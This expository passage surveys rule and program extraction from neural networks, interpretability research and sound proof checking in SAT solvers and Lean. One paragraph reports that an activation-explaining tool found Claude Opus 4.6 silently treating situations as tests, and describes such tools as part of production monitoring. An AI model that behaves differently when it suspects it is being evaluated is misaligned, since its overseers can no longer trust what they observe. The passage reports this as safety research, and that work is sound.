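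TREPAN chooses the value of each feature in its artificial examples separately, based on how common that value is in the training data, so it can combine values that never occur together in reality. Part of the tree may then describe how the network handles impossible cases.

Researchers have since fitted rules to networks that control an agent's actions. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) describes a method that extracts rules from a trained network in the logic language Prolog. The method then edits the rules and keeps only changes that improve the agent's performance, so the final program can differ from the network where the network was wrong. The edited rules may control the agent better, but they no longer describe the original network.

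### Recovering an automaton through queries

Trees like TREPAN's require a fixed list of features, but many networks read sequences of any length. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. The natural symbolic counterpart is a finite automaton, which has a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, an automaton that accepts binary strings with an even number of 1s needs only two states. Each 1 switches the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

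*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L\* to extract automata. L\* learns from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a word is acceptable. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a word on which it fails.

Suppose a network has learned to accept words with an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty word and 0 but rejects 1, so L\* adds a second state, reached by reading 1. The network also rejects 10 and accepts 11, which suggests that reading a 0 in the second state leaves the automaton there and reading a 1 returns it to the first. L\* now has a complete two-state automaton and submits it as an equivalence query.

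The program answers a membership query by running the network on the word. It can't answer an equivalence query by checking every word, because there are infinitely many, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second automaton from the network's internal states. They divide the possible states into regions and treat each region as one state of the automaton. The program explores both automata together, and when they conflict, it runs the network on the words involved. If the automaton from L\* is wrong, the program gives L\* the word as a counterexample. If the regions are too coarse, the program splits one and restarts the comparison.

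The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, but agreement between the automata does not prove that either one matches the network.

The method recovered seven standard test languages in under two seconds each, from networks with 100 units per layer. It also worked on networks with 500 units and on languages that need ten states. An older technique, which divided the network's states into a fixed grid, often produced more than 60,000 states and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

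The extraction also revealed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, scored perfectly on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the program soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The program did not find a good automaton for this network, however. After about three minutes, L\* proposed one with 134 states whose accuracy on the training examples was close to random, and the time limit expired during the next revision. Weiss and colleagues report that this regularly happened with networks that had not properly learned the intended language.

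Later work extended the approach to transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) builds on the method for recurrent networks. A transformer does not carry a single state from one symbol to the next, so one option is to train a recurrent network to imitate it and extract an automaton from that network. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) argues that an automaton extracted this way reflects the recurrent network's internal states. It instead queries the transformer directly and extracts Moore machines, which are automata that produce an output in every state.

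### From small networks to programs

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that converts recurrent networks into Python programs. MIPS is a form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behavior. It searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly in tests, then simplifies the weights without reducing accuracy. Next, it looks for clusters in the network's internal states that could represent bits or integers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 may represent the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, because each value is 1.5 times the integer plus 0.2. MIPS can then list the next state for each combination of input and current state, and search for a short formula that fits the list.

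MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, with networks that had between 1 and 81 internal state values. In one task, it rediscovered the usual way to add binary numbers, one digit at a time with a carry. The researchers formally verified that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly. Their proof applies to the extracted program, not directly to the network.

Some networks were so noisy that a few integers in the list were wrong, and MIPS could not find a formula. Others stored information as continuous quantities instead of distinct values, for example when finding the most common number in a sequence. Michaud and colleagues left transformers and much larger networks to future work.

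*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extended program extraction to small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The method first translates the whole network into a RASP program. The translation is exact if a simpler linear operation can replace the network's normalization steps, but the program is usually enormous. The method then removes parts that have little effect on the output and replaces learned tables of numbers with simple operations, such as "find the previous position".

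One transformer with four layers had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Translating it into a program produced 16,201,616 lines, which the method reduced to three. The short program gives equal attention to every position to get the frequency of each character, then picks the most frequent one.

The method worked mainly on transformers that had learned to handle longer inputs than those in training. It succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks where such models existed, and for 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed on the models that could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues interpret these failures as a sign that those models rely on heuristics that no short program captures. Together with the email example, this suggests that extraction works best on networks that have learned a clean general procedure. A failed extraction can be a sign that a network has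 not learned one, but it does not show what the network does instead.

A program counted as a success if it matched the model on at least 90% of inputs. The largest models had only four layers. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, because language models are trained on such varied data, but they think these models may still contain small programs for individual tasks.

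### Rules for parts of language models

Researchers have described selected parts of larger models. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a head assigns weights to other tokens, usually earlier ones. The weights determine how much information the head takes from each of them. Feed-forward layers then process every token separately.

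In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. They used auxiliary networks to break down the model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time, then looked for rules that predict when a head's output features become active. In a skip-gram rule, an earlier token and the current one activate a feature together. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. In an absence rule, a token suppresses the feature. For example, one feature responds to "://" followed later by "com", as in a web address, but "twitter" weakens the response. In a counting rule, the effect depends on how often something appears.

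The method finds candidate rules in the weights. For each output feature, it takes the 100 input features that would promote it most, and pairs each input feature with the 100 features of the current token that most increase attention to that input feature. It then ranks the 10,000 pairs by strength, or by their effect on a small sample of text. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most with texts that did not activate it at all.

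Absence rules are common, but the paper gives different figures for them. They appear in over a quarter of features even in the first layer, according to the abstract, and in most skip-gram features, according to the results section. The rules do not cover the feed-forward layers, and the output features have no formal description.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a language model to write a Python program for each head. They recorded the head's weights on simple stories, gave the language model a summary, and asked for a program that could predict the weights from the text alone. They measured the match by

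IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where A stands for the head's weights and Â for the program's. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. The programs covered 1,664 heads in four models, the largest with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and cost about $150 to generate.

The researchers also ran the models with programs in place of some heads. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. This is better evidence than overlap alone because it tests whether a program can replace the head. But many of the programs are simple, and often direct most attention to the first token. On question-answering tests, deleting heads lowered performance about as little as replacing them, up to roughly half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in the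 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama.

For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. This suggests the programs capture general patterns more than the particular role of each head. Hayes and colleagues report an average overlap for GPT-2 of 69% in the main text but 61% in the appendix, and they acknowledge that many heads score below 60%. The programs also predict only the attention weights, not what information the heads move or how the feed-forward layers use it.

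Sovrano and colleagues extracted rules from models with up to 7 billion parameters by studying when single internal values affect the answer to an arithmetic problem. A language model first compares right and wrong answers and proposes conditions that might separate them, such as "first operand divisible by 3". The method then replaces groups of internal values with fixed baseline values. If replacing a group changes the studied model's answers, the method divides that group until it finds the individual values responsible. For each of these values, it learns a rule that predicts which problems the replacement will affect.

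Across all their experiments, which included a second task, they located 1,749 influential values. Only 399 of these (23%) had rules that scored at least 0.70 on new cases, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In arithmetic, replacing all the located values together changed at least 97.6% of the tested correct answers to wrong ones, so the search did find values that the models depend on. However, the rules explain little about the calculation. For example, a rule might be that a value matters when the result is between 175 and 200. Someone could use it to predict that removing the value could cause an error on 87 + 95, but it would not show how the model gets 182.

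## How closely extracted rules match the network, and whether people understand them

Extracted rules describe a network only to the extent that both give the same outputs. Fidelity is the probability that the rules and the network agree on an input drawn from a stated distribution. Accuracy is the probability that an output is correct. Rules with perfect fidelity are only as accurate as the network, because they repeat every mistake it makes.

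### How fidelity depends on the inputs

In the previous section, the rule "at least two of a, b, c" exactly described a unit with weights 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.2 and a threshold of 3.5. Suppose further training raises the threshold to 4.05. The total is 4.0 if only a and c are 1, and 3.9 if only b and c are 1, so the unit now stays off in both cases, although the rule predicts that it switches on. If d is also 1, the extra 0.2 lifts both totals above the threshold and the rule is right again. The table gives the rule's fidelity for different input distributions.

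| Inputs that occur, all equally often | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 87.5% |
| The eight with d = 1 | 100% |
| The eight with d = 0 | 75% |
| Only "a and c" and "b and c", without d | 0% |

A longer rule can have higher fidelity. "All three of a, b and c, or two of them together with d" is wrong only when a and b are 1 and the others are 0, so it matches the unit on 15 of the 16 inputs (93.75%). An exact rule is harder to understand: "a and b, or c and d together with at least one of a and b". In larger networks, higher fidelity requires much more complex rules. Huang and colleagues' exact translations of small transformers, for example, are enormous.

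### What tests can establish

Nobody can list every input to a large network, so researchers estimate fidelity from a sample. If the rules and the network disagree at a true rate p, the chance that they agree on all n inputs drawn independently from the input distribution is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a disagreement, the bound is about 0.03%, which would allow about 300,000 disagreements in a billion decisions. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a disagreement.

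The bound also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If d were 1 in all 10,000 tests, the rule for the example unit would pass every one, but it would be wrong a quarter of the time in a setting where d is always 0 and the other inputs vary freely.

A proof that the rules match the network on every input would remove the need for sampling, but no known method can produce such a proof efficiently for every network. Units can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, so a network can represent any logical formula. The rule "always off" has perfect fidelity to such a network exactly when no input makes the formula true, and no known algorithm can check this quickly for all formulas.

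Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) cites a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, meaning no known algorithm is efficient on every instance. Learning rules directly from the data is also NP-hard in many cases. These are worst-case results, so extraction can still succeed on particular networks, as it did in the previous section.

### Copying the network's mistakes or correcting them

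Zhou mainly argues that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When a network misclassifies an input, extracted rules can correct the mistake only by departing from the network's output, which lowers their fidelity. Many researchers had found that extracted rules generalized better than the network they came from. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would reduce their accuracy to the network's.

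How often extracted rules match a network can differ from how often they are correct. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 94% of inputs, and the rules match its answers on 96%. The rules are 98% accurate if they disagree with the network only where it is wrong, and 90% accurate if they disagree only where it is right.

Zhou argues that researchers had confused finding an accurate, readable model with understanding how a network works. Fidelity doesn't matter to people who only want such a model, because the network is just a means of finding it. People who want to understand the network can ignore accuracy instead, and should not welcome rules that outperform the network. An auditor of a network already in use therefore needs fidelity, because rules that corrected the network's mistakes would hide them.

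### Using the rules in place of the network

If engineers deploy the rules and retire the network, the mismatch between them no longer undermines a guarantee. Any proof about the rules is then a proof about the program that actually runs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method called VIPER for this purpose. It turns a network that controls an agent into a decision tree:

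1. Train a network to do the task, and obtain an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s.
2. Run the network several times, recording each situation and the action it chooses.
3. Draw a training set from the record, choosing each situation with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a). Here V(s) is the reward expected from following the network, and min Q(s, a) is the reward after the worst available action.
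4. Fit a decision tree to this training set.
5. Run the tree, record what the network would have done in every situation the tree reaches, and return to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The weights in step 3 focus the tree's training on situations where mistakes lose more points. If the worst action would lose 0.1 points in one situation and a full point in another, the second situation is ten times as likely to enter the training set. Step 5 is necessary because a small error can lead the tree into situations the network would never have entered, and the training set must include examples of how to recover.

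Bastani and colleagues also prove that agreement with the network can be a misleading target. In a small version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the network earns 30 points by walking left and turning down a shaft just before the end. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always goes left matches the network on 9 of 10 moves but misses the shaft and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right matches it on only one of 10 moves but earns more than 29 points from another prize.

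The trees kept all or nearly all of the networks' performance. Cart-pole is the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and half-cheetah is a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Reward, tree | Reward, network | Property established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | After a repair, the paddle never misses |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
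| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five sampled states can change before the action changes |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

The toy Pong proof is the most complete. The game has one paddle at the bottom of the screen and a wall in place of the opponent. Each branch of the tree fixes the paddle's response, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so the researchers could express the game as linear inequalities. They assumed a minimum vertical speed for the ball, and then only had to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument applies after each return.

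Bastani and colleagues used the solver Z3 to search for a counterexample and found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. Either adding one condition at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle fixed the problem, and Z3 then confirmed in under five seconds that no counterexample remained. The original network did not have this fault, so the extraction had introduced it, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

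The remaining proofs cover less. The cart-pole proof uses a linear approximation of the physics and covers only ten steps. The network and its tree both had perfect scores, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at a target, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. To prove stability near the upright position, the researchers had to extract another tree from a conventional controller. They had no formal model of Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree always wins the game.

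The trees were much easier to analyze than the networks. Computing how far a state could change before the tree chose a different action took under three seconds for each of five states. On a comparable neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

A tree that a solver can analyze may still be too large for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always trace the tests behind a VIPER tree's action but cannot carry out a deep tree's computations themselves. In Atari Pong, a tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21, and the tree that scored 21 had 769 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not make the best possible trade-off between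 size and performance, so some of this size is avoidable.

### Models that are interpretable from the start

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes, because such attempts are likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. The limits of fidelity support this position. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere could replace it. When the match is imperfect, a defendant who receives an explanation of a court's risk score cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in their case.

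*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) restricts the argument to high-stakes decisions, where even one error may be unacceptable. Machine learning was developed mainly for tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where single mistakes matter little. The paper gives a more serious example from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary black-box model. It also questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and says that most people do not try to build an interpretable alternative.

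Researchers disagree about whether an interpretable model can perform as well as a neural network, and VIPER provides evidence for both sides. Small decision trees matched networks on several control tasks, so good performance on those tasks did not require a network's complexity. But the trees needed a network to learn from. On cart-pole, a method that trained a tree without copying an expert network reached a reward of only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs.

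The Atari tree also received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. Rudin's argument is therefore most convincing for problems whose inputs are already meaningful measurements, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Photographs and free text first have to be turned into symbols, usually by a neural network.

### What people learned from correct rules

Researchers often measure comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions, but these counts don't test whether people understand the rules. In early work on chess endgames, experts struggled to follow a learned decision tree because it was so complex.

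Muggleton and colleagues tested comprehension directly in 2018. They used the computer scientist Donald Michie's criterion that people must perform a task measurably better after receiving what a machine has learned about it. Participants classified new examples more accurately after seeing logical rules that a program had learned from the training examples. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, describe this as the first demonstration of Michie's criterion, and they went on to ask whether such rules could also do harm. They define the effect of an explanation as

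effect = accuracy after studying examples with explanations − accuracy after studying examples alone

and call the explanation harmful if the result is negative.

Three trials of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) with British undergraduates, German middle-school students and people recruited online found no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the explanations seemed to overwhelm the younger students. The researchers therefore disguised the game as one about nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three copies of the same resource, and these winning combinations correspond to the lines in noughts and crosses.

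Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then answered 15 rotated or flipped versions of the original questions. During training, everyone saw the correct answers, and one group also saw text and pictures based on rules a program had learned. The main analysis covers 58 of the 90 online participants (29 in each group) whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. In the table, a pair means two of a player's marks in a winning combination whose remaining place is free, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect.

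| Positions winnable in | Learned rule | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Make the winning move | None found |
| Two moves | Create two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better than without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Create one pair, so that once the opponent blocks it, the two-move rule applies | Performance fell (p = 0.005) |

The rules were correct, so poor fidelity or accuracy cannot explain the harm. Ai and colleagues propose that a rule helps only within a "cognitive window", which requires the rule to be easier to apply than working out the answer directly. The one-move rule offers no such shortcut, whereas the two-move rule lets a player count pairs instead of imagining every reply.

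The rules must also be simple enough to learn. Ai and colleagues estimate how hard a program is to learn by counting the possible programs of the same size. In this game, there are 32ⁿ possible programs with n clauses (single rules). From participants' written answers, they infer a limit of two clauses (about 1,000 possible programs) for the online group and four (about 1 million) for a group of university students. The three-move strategy has seven clauses (about 34 billion).

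The evidence for this theory is thin. The researchers inferred the limits from the same experiments they used to test the theory. They also tested three kinds of position. Dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by three to account for this gives about 0.017, and the harm is significant at that level but the benefit is not. The university experiment had only nine students in its main comparison, seven of them with explanations, and found no significant effect.

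The written answers suggest that people can play better without understanding the strategy better. In the online group with explanations, only 2 of 37 descriptions of a two-move strategy were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 in the group without explanations. Nobody in any group gave a high-quality description of a three-move strategy. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching complex rules in small steps, starting with simple subgoals.

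### Full accounts of large models

A complete description of a large language model would be far longer than seven clauses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless described the goal of interpretability research as a kind of MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". One popular approach used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activity at a single layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model as poor at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

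Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering toward more immediate problems. Some researchers are more optimistic. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), cites a Goodfire finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The same post also says that researchers originally wanted to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations. A small average error on ordinary text does not show whether they can do so, just as a fidelity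 score does not carry over to a new distribution.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to safety work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has been easier.

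*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. One copy of a language model turns a list of internal values into a text description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the values from the text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret. In checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method helped reveal cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitoring on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

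Anthropic's researchers have full access to the weights of some of the most capable models, yet they have turned to partial descriptions for the safety work they need to do now. This doesn't prove that a full account is impossible, because the team also had urgent reasons to change course, including incidents it needed to investigate and models that increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning.

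## How a proof checker can accept answers from an untrusted network

If a network supplies a certificate with its answer, a much simpler program can check the certificate. That checker is sound if, for every statement φ and every certificate π,

check(φ, π) = accept ⇒ φ follows from the axioms

The network does not appear in this formula, which covers every possible π, so it holds whether π was written by a mathematician, generated by a language model or is just a random string of characters. In *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues proved a theorem of this form about their own checker, and a proof assistant checked their proof. The theorem holds for every "oracle", their word for the source of the certificate, so errors in the source cannot make an accepted answer wrong.

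Soundness does not guarantee that the network will succeed often. A checker that rejects everything is sound, and a useful one may still reject some valid proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) therefore attaches no meaning to the verdict "not certified". A sound checker can still make an unreliable network useful. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof, 3,000 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one, which the checker can then identify.

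### A refutation in three steps

A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. Anyone can check the values it finds by substituting them into the clauses, but when it reports that none exist, it has to supply a proof. For example, the four clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c) and (not a or not c) can be proved unsatisfiable with a rule called resolution, which takes one clause containing a variable and another containing its negation, removes the variable and its negation, and joins what is left.

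| Number | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b | given |
| 2 | a or not b | given |
| 3 | not a or c | given |
| 4 | not a or not c | given |
| 5 | a | 1 and 2, removing b |
| 6 | not a | 3 and 4, removing c |
| 7 | (empty) | 5 and 6, removing a |

Clause 5 follows because clause 2 requires a to be true if b is true, and clause 1 requires a to be true if b is false. An empty clause cannot be true, so no values satisfy all four clauses.

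For each new line, the checker looks up the two earlier clauses, confirms that one contains the variable and the other its negation, and compares the remainder with the new clause. If a network output "not c" as following from clauses 1 and 4, the checker would reject the step, because those clauses give (b or not c). The check is the same however many dead ends the network reached before the three correct steps. Trying every combination of values would also work here, since there are only eight, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations.

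### Proof logs from SAT solvers

SAT solvers are complex, and *Determinism in the Certification of UNSAT Proofs* (2017) mentions a bug in Lingeling, a leading solver, that was discovered after years of use. Solvers therefore write logs of the clauses they derive. Early logs recorded every resolution step, as in the table. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues explain that such logs are easy to check but hard for modern solvers to produce, and that some solvers use techniques that go beyond resolution.

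A newer format called DRAT became the only one supported in SAT competitions in 2014, according to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021). In DRAT, the solver lists only the clauses it adds and deletes, so the checker has to work out why each clause is justified, which can take thousands of small deductions. Blanco, Chihani and Miller describe this as a general trade-off in *Translating between implicit and explicit versions of proof*. Leaving out details makes a certificate smaller and easier to produce, but requires a more sophisticated checker.

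The LRAT format of Cruz-Filipe and colleagues puts the details back as hints, so the checker never has to search. For the four clauses above, an LRAT proof needs two steps. The first adds a as clause 5, with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that a is false, so clause 1 forces b to be true, which makes clause 2 false. The second step adds the empty clause, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then forces c to be true, and this makes clause 4 false.

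Usually, the solver writes a DRAT log, a fast unverified program adds the hints, and a formally verified checker validates the result. A bug in the middle program can waste time but cannot cause a false acceptance, because the verified checker still has to validate its output. In *Happy Ending* (2024), which proves that every set of 30 points with no three on a line contains an empty hexagon, the solver skipped the middle program and sent its hints to the verified checker while it was still running. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking an LRAT proof can now be faster than solving the problem.

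### Two designs for proof assistants

Proof assistants handle much richer statements than lists of clauses, but their designers also try to ensure that users only have to trust a small program. Robin Milner's first proof checker, built at Stanford in 1972, was limited by the computer's memory because it stored every proof in full. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes how Milner solved this in his next system, Edinburgh LCF, which kept theorems and discarded their proofs.

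Milner made "theorem" a protected data type in a new programming language, ML. A program can create a value of this type only by starting from axioms and applying inference rules. The kernel is the code that implements these axioms and rules. If resolution were one of the rules, a program could pass clauses 1 and 2 to the kernel and receive clause 5, but it could not create clause 5 without the kernel. Users can therefore add proof-searching programs of any complexity. A mistake in one of these programs may produce an error message or a useless theorem, but not a false theorem.

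An LCF system leaves no record for an outsider to check. The alternative is the de Bruijn criterion, which *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk) defines as the possibility of independent checking by a small program. A system that meets this criterion stores each proof in full detail, so a skeptic can write a separate checker for it. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) objects that these proofs still easily fill a computer's memory, and that an independent checker is also "a great heap of computer code". Paulson also wants proofs that people can read.

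### Programs that arrive with a proof

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied the idea to running programs from strangers. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read memory only inside the network packet it is examining. The receiver uses the program's instructions to compute a verification condition, a formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The sender computes the same formula, proves it and attaches the proof. If the receiver verifies the proof, the program can run without further checks.

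Suppose every packet has at least 64 bytes and the program reads byte 12. The receiver then requires a proof that 12 is less than the length whenever the length is at least 64, which is easy to prove. If an attacker changes the 12 to 500, the receiver computes a different condition, and no proof of it exists. An attacker who changes it to 13 could supply a valid proof, but the program would still obey the policy. Necula therefore describes tampering as either detected or harmless. "Harmless" means only that the program obeys the policy, and a filter that reads the wrong byte may still discard the wrong packets.

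In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had already used this method to let an operating system run programs from untrusted sources. Necula reports that packet filters with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent filters written in a popular language whose interpreter checked every memory access.

The sender must find the proof, which is the hard part, and Necula doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size. AI has since made finding proofs much easier. De Moura (2026), chief architect of the Lean proof assistant, describes in his talk *Lean* how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and then proved that decompression recovers the original data for every input under one gibibyte.

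### From model output to kernel

De Moura also shows a much shorter AI-written proof. The theorem is that 2 × sum(n) = n × (n + 1), where the function sum adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. The file starts with a placeholder, `sorry`, where the proof should be.

1. The model replaces the placeholder with text. The text consists of tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on n" or "rewrite with this equation".
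2. Lean elaborates the statement, which means that it fills in what the text leaves implicit. Here n is a natural number and × is multiplication of natural numbers.
3. Lean runs the tactics. Induction splits the problem into two goals. For n = 0, both sides are 0. For the step from n to n + 1, the left side becomes 2(n + 1) + 2 × sum(n). The theorem for n turns this into 2(n + 1) + n(n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2), as required. If a tactic fails, Lean returns an error and the model can try again.
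4. The tactics build a proof term, an expression that contains the whole proof. Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as a term of that type. This term applies the principle of induction to a proof for 0 and a function that turns any proof for n into a proof for n + 1.
5. The kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. If they match, Lean accepts the theorem.

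The kernel does not use the tactics themselves. In Freer and Subramanian (2026), *Lecture 14*, three differently written proofs of a simple fact all produce the same term. The AI explained its strategy for the sum theorem in ordinary language, but Lean does not check such explanations.

In another 2026 talk, de Moura gives an example of a rejected proof. To prove that 3 is odd, a user must supply a number k for which 3 = 2k + 1. Lean accepts the proof with k = 1 and rejects it with k = 2.

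### What the guarantee depends on

Trusting an accepted proof requires trusting everything in the trusted base, listed in the table below, but not the network or the tactics.

| Part of the trusted base | What a fault could do |
|---|---|
| Statement and definitions | Lean accepts a correct proof of something nobody meant to claim |
| Parser and elaboration of the statement | The formal statement differs from what a reader understands |
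| Logic and axioms | A contradiction makes every statement provable, including false ones |
| Kernel | An invalid proof passes |
| Handling of stored proofs | A theorem enters the library without a kernel check |
| Compiler | The running kernel behaves differently from its source code |
| Sandbox and comparison tool | Code hidden in a submission changes the statement or the verdict |
| Display of the verdict | A rejection appears as an acceptance |
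| Operating system and hardware | Any result changes after a correct calculation, or during one |

The table includes elaboration only because Lean must elaborate the statement as well as the proof. If Lean elaborates the proof wrongly, the kernel still checks the resulting term, so at worst a good proof fails. If Lean elaborates the statement wrongly, the kernel may accept a valid proof of a different statement. Philipp found a similar problem in Sundance, a solver that ignored commands limiting where an assumption applied. Sundance produced a valid proof for the wrong problem, and a verified checker accepted it.

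Lean has three standard axioms: two propositions that imply each other are equal, equivalent objects become equal when a construction groups them together, and an element can be chosen from any nonempty type. A command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and an unfinished proof appears in that list as an extra axiom. Even experts can misjudge the rules of a logic. Gordon recalls that the first rules for definitions in HOL, a descendant of LCF, seemed "obviously correct" until two people independently noticed that a definition could introduce a contradiction.

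The compiler matters more if a proof relies on a long calculation. Lean can run the calculation as compiled code, which Freer and Subramanian say can be 10,000 times faster than running it in the kernel. The result then enters the proof as an axiom, so a compiler error could make a false result look proven. The compiler also matters for verified software, because a proof about source code does not rule out errors in its translation into machine code.

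Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of code and could contain faults. Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be malicious. A trusted person writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, confirms that its statement and definitions match the trusted file, and checks which axioms it uses. It can then check the proof with several independently written kernels, so an invalid proof would have to get past all of them.

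Engineers can also verify a checker with another proof assistant. Philipp had AI agents write checkers for several kinds of solver, along with proofs that the checkers were sound. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the proofs or the 87,245 lines of code in the three fast checkers. Users no longer had to trust the solvers or the agents, but they still had to trust the proof assistant's kernel, the compilers and the specifications. In testing, a deliberately altered checker still passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp then extended the verification to cover the choice of verdict, though not the code that prints it.

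### The checker's verdict as a training signal

Reinforcement learning makes a network's rewarded outputs more likely. For theorem proving, the reward can be 1 if Lean accepts a proof and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the share of attempts that Lean accepts.

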